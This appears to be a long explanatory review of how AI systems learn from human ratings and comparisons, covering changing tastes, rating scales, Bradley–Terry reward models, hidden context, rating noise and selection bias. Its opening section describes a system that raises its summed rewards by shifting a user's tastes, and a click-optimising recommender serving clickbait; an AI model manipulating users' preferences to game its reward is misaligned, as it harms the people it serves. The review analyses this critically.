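| The user after the last story | 60 | 90 |

The puns were very bad by the user's original taste but very good by their final taste, by which even the first three evenings were excellent. All the ratings were honest, and even if we knew the user's taste exactly at every moment, we still wouldn't know which row to use. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their model, which assumes complete knowledge of what people want and how it changes.

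They compare eight ways of defining success and find problems with all of them. Adding up the ratings from each evening rewards the system for changing the user whenever the change raises the total over the evenings it plans for. In our example, this happens if the system plans for more than six evenings. Judging every evening by the user's final taste gives the system even more freedom to change the user, since the user's earlier objections no longer count.

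Judging by the original taste prevents the user from growing out of anything, even if it seems safer. It also depends on when the developers measure that taste. If they first survey the user on the fourth evening, they will record as "original" a taste that the system created. Carroll and colleagues add the case of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to dislike that life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into it.

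A system that optimizes only for the next story's rating would never start using the puns, because a plain story would always get a higher rating that evening. But such systems can still influence people. For example, a recommender that optimizes only for the next click can show clickbait that makes users trust it less over time.

The most cautious of the eight definitions allows the system to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing according to every taste the user could come to have. If the user would otherwise have read a plain story every evening, this rules out the puns. It would also rule out introducing the user to poetry if the numbers were the same, although many people would call that education. Carroll and colleagues use a similar change of story to show that our view of an influence can depend on details the mathematics leaves out. Their examples are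 as artificial as this one, so they show that each definition can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

### Values and reasons behind preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong place to start because people derive them from values and reasons. A user might prefer one story to another because they find it funnier, more original or more honest, and a system that knows only the preference can't predict which other stories they would prefer.

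They describe a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as humor and originality, weighs those standards against each other for the situation at hand, and then decides. Our simple model of the user, with a fixed weight of 2 for humor and −1 for length, leaves out most of the second step. After a funeral, the same user may still recognize that a story is funny but give its humor no weight.

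Sometimes a person weighs two options without reaching a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good. Giving each option a single number can't represent this, because either one number is higher, which implies a preference, or the numbers are equal, which implies the options are equally good.

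Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an AI system to meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than match a user's preferences. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant recognizes that it may be wrong about what the user wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the user's values, lets those values develop without manipulation, and considers other people.

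According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already do something close to this. People who give feedback for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would personally like to receive.

A role can settle questions that preferences leave open. Whichever row of the table we favor, a good storyteller for hire might be expected to introduce a new style openly and return to the old one if the reader objects. But the role doesn't determine whether a particular reader likes puns, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. The assistant must also distinguish healthy changes in a user's values from manipulation, a judgment that Carroll and colleagues could not avoid either.

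### The case for stable tastes

Much of this evidence, however, concerns hard questions, such as how harmful a prompt is or whether an AI should discuss slavery. People may well improvise their answers to these, but it doesn't follow that they improvise when asked whether they enjoyed a short story, because a reader who laughed aloud already has a reaction to report.

Proponents of this view accept that it has limits. Ghafouri and colleagues think people probably do have stable preferences between clearly better and worse answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

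There is also some evidence that individual tastes persist from one item to the next. In a study of images rather than stories, Maerten and colleagues had modest success predicting how one person's taste differed from another's, which would have been impossible if people had made up their ratings at random.

Predictable ratings also don't show that the preference existed before the question. Our fourth reader might build an opinion from scratch after every story, always giving the most weight to the laughs, and a system could predict those ratings well. For choosing tomorrow's story, an opinion built the same way each time is as useful as a stored one. The difference matters when something, such as a new question on the rating screen, changes how the reader builds the opinion.

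### Separating a noisy preference from an absent one

A user can rate the same story 9 today and 5 next week either because their preference is noisy or because they have none, so a large difference between two ratings doesn't show which is true. The system has to check whether scores averaged over repeated ratings still depend on the story, and whether the ratings depend on something that shouldn't matter.

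Suppose the system asks three users to rate a humorous story and a plain one many times, with enough time in between for them to forget their earlier answers. Half the time it first asks whether the story was fun, and half the time it first asks whether the story was well written. Their average ratings might be:

| User | Humorous, after "fun" | Humorous, after "well written" | Plain, after "fun" | Plain, after "well written" |
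|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a noisy preference | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no opinion | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Builds an opinion from the question | 8 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The user with a noisy preference favors the humorous story under both questions, however scattered the individual ratings are. The user who builds an opinion from the question favors the humorous story under one question and the plain story under the other. This user's ratings average 6.5 for the humorous story and 5.5 for the plain one, but that small lead depends on asking the two questions equally often.

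A user who seems to have no opinion may instead like both stories equally. The system can offer "no opinion" and "equally good" as separate answers, since people who would otherwise make up a number may choose "no opinion". It can also include a garbled story to check that the user is paying attention. It could slightly improve one story to test whether the user likes both equally or can't compare them. The improvement should break a tie, but it may not help someone who is torn between a very funny story and a very moving one.

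The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. Supporters of the measurement view could say that this user has a settled preference and that one of the questions adds a systematic error. They would need evidence from outside the ratings, such as which story the user picks without being asked a question first. If the user regularly picks the humorous one, the ratings given after the "fun" question are probably closer to a real preference. If the choice depends on what the user happened to be thinking about as much as the ratings do, there may be no settled preference for either set of ratings to measure.

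## Does a rating carry more than a ranking?

Suppose we know only that a user always gives a better story a higher number. This rules out the backward reader, but the ratings still give us only ordinal information, which is the order of the stories. Cardinal information would also include how much better one story is than another. If we can learn only the order, it seems simpler to skip the numbers and ask the user which of two stories is better.

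Suppose a system writes in two styles. The user rates every story in style A 3, while stories in style B get a 2 half the time and a 4 half the time. Both styles have an average rating of 3, but the user's average liking for them depends on the size of the steps:

| Step from 2 to 3 | Step from 3 to 4 | Average liking for A | Average liking for B | Better style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
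| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | A |

Liking here means how much more a user likes a story than one rated 2. Users in all three rows give the same ratings, so we can't tell from the ratings which style to prefer. Ordinary comparisons don't help either, because a user who reads one story in each style will prefer the one in style B half the time, whichever row describes them.

### When averages can be compared

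Sometimes one style has the higher average however the user spaces the numbers. To check for this, we compare the share of each style's stories rated at least as high as each number on the scale. If one style's share is never lower and is higher for at least one number, its average is higher under any spacing. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Neither style A nor style B dominates the other, because A has a larger share of stories rated at least 3 (100% against 50%) and B has a larger share rated at least 4 (50% against none). If style B had earned 3s and 4s instead of 2s and 4s, it would have dominated A.

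Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that even passing this test may not be enough, because each answer covers a range of feeling. They studied surveys in which people choose between a few descriptions of their happiness, and gave this example:

| Answer | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 15% |
| Pretty happy | 25% | 30% |
| Not too happy | 55% | 55% |

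Group Y can be happier on average than group X, even though more of group X's members chose the top answer and no more of them chose the bottom one. This is possible because group X's answers are more spread out. Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in each group and both groups draw the lines between the answers in the same places, at 0 and 1. The curves that match these answers have an average of −0.18 for group X and −0.14 for group Y.

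Bond and Lang's general result covers any two groups whose happiness follows distributions of the same shape, with no upper or lower limit, but possibly with different centers and spreads. Unless the spreads are exactly equal, the two cumulative distributions cross. We can then stretch the happiness scale on one side of the crossing until the averages change order, without changing anyone's answer. Estimated spreads are almost never exactly equal, so Bond and Lang conclude that happiness surveys can almost never rank two groups' average happiness without further assumptions. The same argument applies to a user's average liking for two styles of story.

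Bond and Lang found that the assumed distribution of happiness affects results in real data. Depending on which way they skewed it, Ghana ranked as either the happiest country in their comparison or the third least happy. In the published version of their paper, *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), they reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research using transformations they consider plausible.

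We could compare medians instead. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* notes that the spacing of the scale doesn't affect them. But a median doesn't reflect how good the best stories are or how bad the worst ones are, and that is the only difference between styles A and B.

### How evenly people space their ratings

Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, replies that Bond and Lang describe what would follow if people used scales very unevenly, but don't show that people do. He argues that someone who wants to be understood has a reason to space the numbers evenly, because that is how others will probably read them. Scales can also be useful without being perfectly cardinal, as long as the departures are too small to change the conclusions.

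Plant cites an experiment in which people rated their own height from "very short" to "very tall". Their ratings rose in almost a straight line with their measured height. In another study, people placed labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000 and spaced them roughly equally.

Bond and Lang had already discussed the height experiment and don't think it settles the matter. We can check whether ratings of height are evenly spaced because everyone agrees on what an extra centimeter is, but happiness and liking for a story have no agreed unit.

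*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* asked participants in the US and UK to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then move sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed to them. The study scored the unevenness of each person's spacing by dividing the standard deviation of the steps between numbers by its largest possible value. Equal steps score 0, and a scale whose whole range lies in one step scores 1. The 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks averaged about 0.17. This method relies on people being able to report their own spacing, but other methods gave similar results.

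This mild unevenness can be enough to reverse a result. Suppose style B earned a 2 half the time and a 5 the other half, averaging 3.5 against style A's 3. The styles would be level if the step from 2 to 3 were twice as large as each of the next two steps. On a ten-point scale, the most even spacing with this property has a score of only 0.07. So an ordinary amount of unevenness could cancel a half-point lead, but only if it fell in the right part of the scale.

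The study also reanalyzed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 25% of their results could change direction under a plausible spacing of the rating points, compared with about 60% under any spacing that kept the ratings in order. Precise estimates were much less likely to change direction. The relative sizes of effects, such as how much extra income would make up for being unemployed, were more sensitive to the spacing. So the numbers seem to carry more than an order, but they are more reliable for showing whether a clear effect is positive or negative than for showing how many times larger one effect is than another.

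### Decisions that need more than an order

A ranking is enough to pick the best of four finished stories for a single user. If the user rated them 5, 7, 4 and 6, they like the second story best, provided that higher ratings mean greater liking.

A ranking isn't enough when a system can't be sure how a story will be rated. If its next story in style B could earn a 2 or a 4, the system has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss when choosing between styles A and B.

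Predicting trade-offs can also require more than a ranking. This user rated the humorous long story above the plain short one, so humor matters more to them than brevity. The ranking doesn't show how much more, so we can't predict whether humor would still make up for the length if the story were three times as long.

Averaging over users is even harder. Suppose a change to a story raises one user's rating from 6 to 7 and lowers another's from 5 to 4. To decide whether the change is an improvement overall, we need to know how a one-point change in the first user's rating compares with a one-point change in the second's.

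Comparisons can reveal the size of differences if the system asks about gambles. It could offer the user either a story like those they rated 3 or a coin flip between one like those they rated 2 and one like those they rated 4. A user who regularly takes the coin flip should get style B, whatever they meant by the numbers. Inconsistent choices can also reveal the size of differences, because the Bradley–Terry model uses how often a user picks one story over another to estimate how much more they like it. But this replaces an assumption about the spacing of ratings with the model's assumption about how people make random errors.

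### Ratings from users with different scales

When several people rate the same outputs, their ratings can be more useful than rankings alone, even if we know nothing about how each person uses the scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove this for reviewers who agree on which items are better but score them differently. Each reviewer's scores must rise with quality, but the scoring rule can otherwise be anything, even one chosen by an adversary to mislead us.

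In the simplest case, there are two stories and two reviewers, and a coin flip decides who rates which story. Nobody has rated both, so an order gives no information and we can only guess. Suppose the reviewers would give these scores:

| | Better story | Worse story |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh reviewer | 4 | 3 |
| Generous reviewer | 9 | 7 |

If we always pick the story with the higher score, we pick whichever one the generous reviewer rated, and we are right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every pair of reviewers.

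Their solution is to pick the higher-scored story with a probability that depends on the difference between the scores, d. One version uses

probability = ½ × (1 + d/(1 + d))

If the generous reviewer rates the better story, it scores 9 and the worse story scores 3. The difference is 6, so we pick the better story with a probability of 13/14, or about 93%. If the generous reviewer rates the worse story, it scores 7 and the better story scores 4, so we pick the better story with a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. The average of the two probabilities is about 53%, slightly better than guessing.

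This works because the difference between the scores is larger when the generous reviewer has the better story (6 instead of 3), so we follow the scores more often when the better story has the higher score. Similar reasoning applies to any pair of reviewers, even if we don't know which one is generous. But the opponent can make the advantage arbitrarily small.

The method also works for larger problems. If half of a group rates one story and half rates the other, comparing means or medians can be no better than guessing for some combinations of reviewers, however large the group is. Pairing the scores, applying the random rule to each pair and taking a majority vote always does better than guessing. Wang and Shah also prove that using scores can be more accurate than using only rankings when each reviewer sees two items from a longer list, if every true ranking is equally likely beforehand.

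This protection makes the random rule less accurate when reviewers score exactly. In one simulation with two such reviewers, the random rule was right about 62.5% of the time, while picking the higher score was always right. When one reviewer added a full point to scores that otherwise ran from 0 to 1, the random rule was right about 54.5% of the time and picking the higher score was no better than guessing. A developer who has good reason to trust a model of scale use should therefore probably use that model. Wang and Shah also limit their claim to careful reviews, since people who rate quickly may give scores that don't match their own rankings.

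*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) reaches a less encouraging result for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its model, every story has a score between 0 and 1, and each user gives a thumbs-up to stories that score above a personal threshold, which the system doesn't know. All users agree on the order of the stories and never make mistakes.

A user helps separate two stories only if the user's threshold lies between their scores. If the stories score 0.70 and 0.72 and thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only 2% of users will rate the two stories differently. The system would need 50 users on average to find one who does, whereas any user asked to compare the stories could separate them.

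Villemaud and colleagues prove that the expected number of users needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, however few stories there are, because two stories may be almost exactly tied. They therefore study nearly perfect rankings, with only a few stories out of place. The number of users needed for such a ranking of n stories grows in proportion to n², whereas the number of comparisons people need to sort the stories completely grows like n log n. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 users and about 660 comparisons for 100 stories. The ranking takes even more users when few of them have thresholds in the range where most stories lie.

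These results are compatible with Wang and Shah's because Villemaud and colleagues ask which kind of feedback to collect, whereas Wang and Shah ask whether to keep the numbers or only their order when the same people have already judged the same items. Together, the results suggest that developers should keep the numbers they have but ask for comparisons when they need a fine ranking.

Comparisons may have an even greater advantage in a system that serves one user. In Villemaud and colleagues' model, another user's threshold can separate two stories that the first user rates the same, but only because all users agree on the order. If tastes differ, another user's ratings may not show which story the first user prefers, and the simplest solution is to ask the first user to compare the two.

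### Good and bad outputs look alike in comparisons

A user who compares two terrible stories still has to pick one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an added constant. Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of −9 and −10, so the system can learn which story the user prefers without learning whether either was worth reading.

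Ratings of 2 and 3 would at least suggest that the system should try something else, unless the user grades as harshly as the schoolteacher. A developer who wants to avoid numbers could let users answer "neither", or ask whether they would rather read the story or nothing.

### How a reward model combines comparisons

Developers usually train one reward model on comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when those people want different things and the model isn't told who made each choice. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't available to the model.

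Suppose three of a system's five users share one taste and the other two share another. Each always picks the story they like more:

| Story | Liking, three users | Liking, two users | Average liking | Comparisons won, averaged over the other stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun story | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 60% |
| Mystery | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 70% |
| War story | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 20% |

The pun story has the highest average liking and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. But a Bradley–Terry model trained on these comparisons will give the mystery the highest score, because the mystery wins 40% of its comparisons with the pun story and all of those with the war story, for an average of 70%.

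Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens in general. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks outputs by their average win rate, which is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. The ranking can therefore depend on stories that nobody would choose. If the system drops the war story, the pun story comes first with 60% of the vote.

Users can also gain by lying. If the three who love puns pretend to like the mystery least, its average falls to 40% and the pun story wins.

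Regression on how much each user liked each story would recover the averages in the table and put the pun story first. The system has ratings instead, so it recovers those averages only if users space their ratings evenly and use steps of the same size. Comparisons were meant to avoid that assumption, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method can always recover the order of average liking from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Comparisons do recover that order, apart from some unusual cases, if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output.

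The loss matters most when a few people care a great deal. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, an assistant advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The minority who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. But averaging ratings can give too much influence to people with extreme preferences, or to people who merely use extreme numbers.

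The same problem can arise with one user. If we replace the five users in the table with five evenings, the pun story is this user's favorite on three evenings and least favorite on two. A model without information about the user's moods will again rank the mystery first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that learns a range of scores for each output, which can show that hidden context exists without identifying it. They tested this on comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The drop correctly suggested that something missing from the model's input was affecting people's choices.

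They then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, to penalize answers that might be harmful. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The best cautious version did so for 13.4%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This helps a system avoid outputs that some people may strongly object to, though it doesn't recover the average.

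### What the scores describe

Pukdee and colleagues ask what a reward model learns if people don't have fixed scores in mind. They start with the probability that one output beats another, for each pair of outputs. If some set of scores can produce all these probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula, training with enough data recovers those scores. Otherwise, it finds the scores that come closest to producing the probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

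For example, suppose a user prefers the pun story to the mystery, the mystery to the war story and the war story to the pun story, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores can represent these circular preferences. If all three pairs appear equally often, the model will give the stories equal scores and predict a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. If one pair appears more often, the scores will shift to better match the user's choices on that pair.

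A perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model doesn't show that its scores measure how much people like the outputs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model always fits if the winning and losing outputs are generated independently for each prompt. A developer could arrange this by labeling everything from a stronger system as the winner and everything from a weaker system as the loser. Each output's score would then measure how much more likely the stronger system was to produce it, even if nobody had read it.

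The choice of comparisons also limits what the model can learn. If a system compares pun stories only with other pun stories and mysteries only with other mysteries, the data can't show which kind the user prefers. Pukdee and colleagues find that the amount of data the model needs depends on what they call the connectivity of the comparisons, and on how clearly people prefer one output to the other.

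### Collecting ratings and comparisons together

Comparing two stories takes more effort than rating one, especially if they are long, because the user has to read both and keep them in mind. But a rating scale has a maximum, so if a user gives ten stories full marks, you can't tell from the ratings which one to recommend first.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published studies favor comparisons over ratings, and the only exception they know of is Wang and Shah. They argue that discarding ratings would still be wasteful, because ratings are much more abundant. Their method, SCoRa, uses both to estimate one set of scores.

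SCoRa treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary output that the user would consider neither good nor bad. The method learns that output's score along with all the others. A story rated above neutral is treated as preferred to the imaginary output, and one rated below neutral as less preferred. This gives the comparisons a reference point, which they otherwise lack. The method always has a single best estimate, and raising a story's rating can never lower its estimated score relative to the neutral point.

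Fageot and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, collecting both ratings and comparisons can give more accurate results than collecting either alone. This happens when the order of the best items matters most and the system concentrates its comparisons on those items. For example, a user of a story generator could quickly rate every story and then compare only the ones they gave full marks.

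SCoRa assumes that a person's ratings and comparisons reflect the same underlying score, and it was tested on synthetic data with known scores. This assumption may not hold for people, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers often chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. If a user rates war stories higher but usually picks comedies, SCoRa will produce a compromise between the two answers. A better system would detect the disagreement and find out which answer reflects what the user wants to read.

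## How much rating error disappears with more ratings?

More ratings average out random error but not systematic error, such as points added out of politeness. The measurement view is therefore strongest if most rating error is random, or if a model can include the causes of the rest. On the other three views, much of the gap between a rating and what the user wants should persist from one rating to the next.

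### Averaging and its limit

The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation across stories that would reappear if the user rated the same stories afresh. Suppose the repeatable part of a user's ratings has a variance of 3, and random error adds a variance of 2. The reliability of one rating is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. Averaging four independent ratings of each story cuts the error variance from 2 to 0.5 and raises the reliability to 3/3.5, or about 0.86. In general, if one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has

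reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.6, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 4(0.6) / (1 + 3(0.6)) = 0.86. Ten ratings would give 0.94 and twenty would give 0.97. This reliability also determines how far a shrinkage estimate moves toward the user's own average.

Now suppose that this user is the polite reader, who adds two points to every humorous story:

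| Ratings of one humorous story | Typical random error in the average | Politeness bonus | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 2 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 2 | 2.00 |

A hundred ratings remove 90% of the random error but less than a fifth of the total.

The bonus can make the ratings more reliable but less accurate. If half of the stories are humorous, the bonus is 0 or 2 points equally often, so its variance is 1. If the reader's liking is unrelated to humor, the bonus raises the repeatable variance from 3 to 4 and the reliability of one rating from 0.6 to 0.67.

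### What two ratings of the same story reveal

A system can measure random error by asking for each rating twice. If the two errors are independent, the average squared difference between the ratings is twice the error variance. For example, if the average squared difference is 4, the error variance is 2, and the rest of the variation across stories is repeatable. But this method doesn't show how much of the repeatable variation comes from liking the stories and how much comes from politeness.

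Suppose that two ratings are M + U₁ and M + U₂, where M is a hidden quantity and U₁ and U₂ are errors. Kotlarski proved in 1967 that if M, U₁ and U₂ are independent and meet a technical condition, the joint distribution of the two ratings determines the distributions of M, U₁ and U₂, up to a shift (*Kotlarski's Theorem*). We could therefore learn whether a user finds most stories fairly good or loves half and dislikes the rest, even if random error blurs the two groups together.

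The shift remains because adding a point to M and subtracting a point from both errors leaves every measurement the same. Researchers usually settle this by assuming that one of the errors averages zero. That assumption would be false for a user who adds two points to every story's rating, and no one could tell from the ratings.

The polite reader's bonus applies only to humorous stories, so it doesn't shift all ratings equally. If M is whatever the two ratings have in common, it includes the bonus. If M is liking alone, the bonus is part of both errors, so the errors aren't independent and the lemma doesn't apply. A scale that stops at 10 also makes independence less plausible, because a user can rate a perfect story too low but not too high.

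A similar problem arises when users remember their earlier ratings. Suppose a user means to rate a story 6, hits 7 by mistake, and a week later remembers the 7 and repeats it. The error now appears in both ratings, so it looks like part of the user's taste. With the variances above, a reliability of 0.6 would look like 0.8 if the user copied their first rating half the time and rated afresh otherwise. If the user always copied it, the reliability would look perfect, but four ratings would contain no more information than one.

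A longer wait between ratings gives the user more time to forget their earlier rating, but their taste may also change in the meantime. Having the user rate each story three times can help separate this change from random error. Suppose a user rates many stories once a week for three weeks, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.60 from one week to the next but only 0.48 over two weeks. Random error alone would lower both correlations equally. If taste drifts at a steady rate, these figures imply that a single rating has a reliability of 0.75 and that the user's taste correlates at 0.8 from one week to the next. The calculation still assumes that the errors are independent, which may be false if the user remembers their earlier ratings.

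A system that generates stories can also write a new story with the same length, style and density of jokes, so the user has no earlier rating to remember. But any difference in quality between the two stories will look like random error.

### How consistently people repeat a rating

Re-rating studies measure this inconsistency by asking people to judge the same items again. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films. Sami (2009), in *Explanations and Interface Variations*, describes the users' consistency in that study as fairly high, at 60%. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, examined the inconsistency as noise in recommender systems.

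Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, asked 67 people to watch ten film and television trailers and rate them on a five-star scale in five rounds. They analyzed the ratings of five trailers; the other five were meant to interfere with participants' memories of their earlier ratings. About 35% of participants rated consistently, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. For the trailer with the least consistent ratings, only one participant in ten gave the same rating every time. If participants still remembered some of their earlier ratings, these figures understate the inconsistency.

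Inconsistency puts a limit, which researchers call the magic barrier, on how accurately any system can predict ratings. Suppose a user rates a story 6 half the time and 8 half the time, for reasons that the system can't observe. The best prediction is 7, which is always wrong by one point. For many users and items, the barrier is

barrier = √(average variance of a user's repeated ratings of one item)

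Jasberg and Sizov estimated a barrier of about 0.73 stars from the 213 sets of five ratings in which someone had changed their rating at least once. Including the 122 sets in which all five ratings were the same would lower the estimate to about 0.58.

They also applied their results to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings. If the contest ratings were as inconsistent as the trailer ratings, the barrier would be about 0.67 stars. The winning system's typical error was 0.86 stars, so perfect predictions of each person's average rating would have reduced the error by about a fifth. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people who rate a film once are as inconsistent as people who rate a trailer five times.

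More ratings don't lower the barrier, because it limits the prediction of a single future rating. A thousand ratings could establish that a user's average for a story is exactly 7, and a system could still miss the next rating by a point. The average is more useful for choosing what to write, and with enough ratings the system can estimate it to any precision. The barrier also contains no systematic error, so a system that reached it would have learned exactly how much a polite reader raises ratings for humor.

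The barrier also makes it harder to judge whether a system has improved. Jasberg and Sizov compared three artificial recommenders on the same people's ratings of the same trailers, and the ranking of the recommenders changed from round to round. One recommender always predicted each person's average rating, which no other system could beat in the long run, but it came last in some rounds.

Ratings of generated text are similarly inconsistent, including the chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. More ratings would average out the random part of this inconsistency, but not the lasting differences between people that Raj's method corrects.

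### Ratings that follow a displayed number

Users of MovieLens re-rated films more consistently when the site showed them an accurate prediction of their rating. This may only be because the prediction gave them a number to copy, not because it reduced random error. Cosley and colleagues tested this by randomly raising some predictions, lowering others and leaving the rest alone. Users' ratings tended to move in the same direction as the predictions.

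Those users were rating films from memory, so the prediction may have replaced what they had forgotten. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, therefore asked people to rate television programs immediately after watching them. In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Most of them saw a rating, supposedly predicted for them by a recommender system, that the researchers had in fact set at either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5:

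| Displayed prediction | Average rating if shown before watching | Average rating if shown after watching |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. If the displayed number had worked by changing how much people enjoyed the episode, it should have had a larger effect when they saw it before watching. The timing made no significant difference, which suggests that the number affected the rating (r) more than the liking (u). But with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on enjoyment.

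The effect also depended on whether people trusted the system. When the researchers described it as an early version still being tested, the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 197 people watched programs that a working recommender had chosen for them. The researchers showed some of them the real predicted rating and showed others one that was 1.5 stars higher or lower. Raising the prediction increased people's ratings by about a quarter of a star, and lowering it reduced them by about the same amount, roughly a sixth of the change in the prediction. A third experiment, with jokes, found that the effect grew in proportion to the size of the change.

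Whether more ratings would remove the error caused by displaying a number depends on where that number comes from. Suppose a user would rate a certain kind of story 6 if no number were displayed, and moves a sixth of the way toward any number on the screen. If the screen always shows other readers' average of 9, the user will rate these stories 6.5, however many they read. If it shows the system's own prediction, the error can shrink with each rating. A prediction of 8 produces a rating of 6.33. If the system uses that as its next prediction, the user rates the next story 6.06, and the ratings soon settle at 6. Until then, the system will seem more accurate than it is, because its predictions influence the ratings it uses to check them.

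These studies also suggest roughly when systematic error becomes larger than random error. Jasberg and Sizov's barrier implies a typical random error of about 0.73 stars in one rating from an inconsistent user, nearly three times the quarter-star effect of a misleading prediction. But random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so averaging nine ratings would reduce it to about the size of the prediction's effect. Beyond nine ratings, changing the screen could reduce error more than collecting further ratings.

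The simplest change is to hide the predicted rating until the user has rated the story. If the system has to display a prediction, using a graphical format can help a little. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that graphical displays distorted ratings less than numerical ones, but no design removed the distortion completely. A developer could also vary the displayed number at random, measure its average effect and subtract that effect from the ratings. This correction assumes the number affects everyone equally, which would be wrong for users who ignore it.

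### Choosing what to rate

The average of a user's ratings can mislead even when every rating is accurate, because people choose what to rate. Suppose a user reads ten stories full of puns and would give five of them a 9 and the other five a 4. The user rates all five of the better stories but only one of the others. The average rating is (5 × 9 + 4)/6, or about 8.2, whereas the average across all ten stories would be 6.5. If this habit continues, a thousand more stories will produce the same average.

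With the information that the user rates every good story and a fifth of the bad ones, the system could correct the average to 6.5 by counting each low rating five times. However, its data show only that four stories have no rating. The user may have disliked them, been too busy to rate them, or had no strong feelings about them.

In its review of earlier research on recommender systems, *Less Can Be More* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways selection affects ratings. People mostly consume things they expect to like, and they are more likely to rate things that pleased or annoyed them than things that left them indifferent. The paper's own data came from 6,724 active MovieLens users, who had given about 3.9 million ratings with a median of 3.5 stars out of 5. Because these users chose which films to watch and which to rate, the high median doesn't show that most films are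 good, or even that the users think so.

Sun and colleagues found that adding other people's ratings can also make recommendations worse. They divided users into an optimistic group and a pessimistic group, whose members gave more than 30% of their films three stars or fewer. One algorithm they tested bases its predictions on similar users. Training it on only the pessimistic group's ratings, instead of everyone's, raised the precision of its top eight recommendations for that group from 27% to 32%, even though this left less data. Training on one group's ratings did not significantly improve recommendations for optimistic users or from two other algorithms. The study can't show whether pessimistic users gave more low ratings because they graded harshly, watched films they didn't enjoy, or took more trouble to rate the bad ones.

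A better way to measure selection is to ask people to rate items they didn't choose. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) used ratings of songs that listeners had chosen to rate and of songs picked at random. The songs picked at random received many more low ratings.

A story generator could change its interface in the same way, for example by asking users to rate one story in ten, chosen at random. This removes the error only if users answer when asked. If they skip the question after bad stories, the system again needs an assumption about the missing ratings. Random requests also can't provide ratings of the kinds of story the system has stopped writing.

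### Rating against recent performance

People may also judge an output against the system's recent performance. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that when people trained an agent by rewarding or punishing its actions, their feedback on an action depended on the agent's current behavior. For example, a trainer might praise a clumsy attempt early on and criticize the same attempt once the agent could do better.

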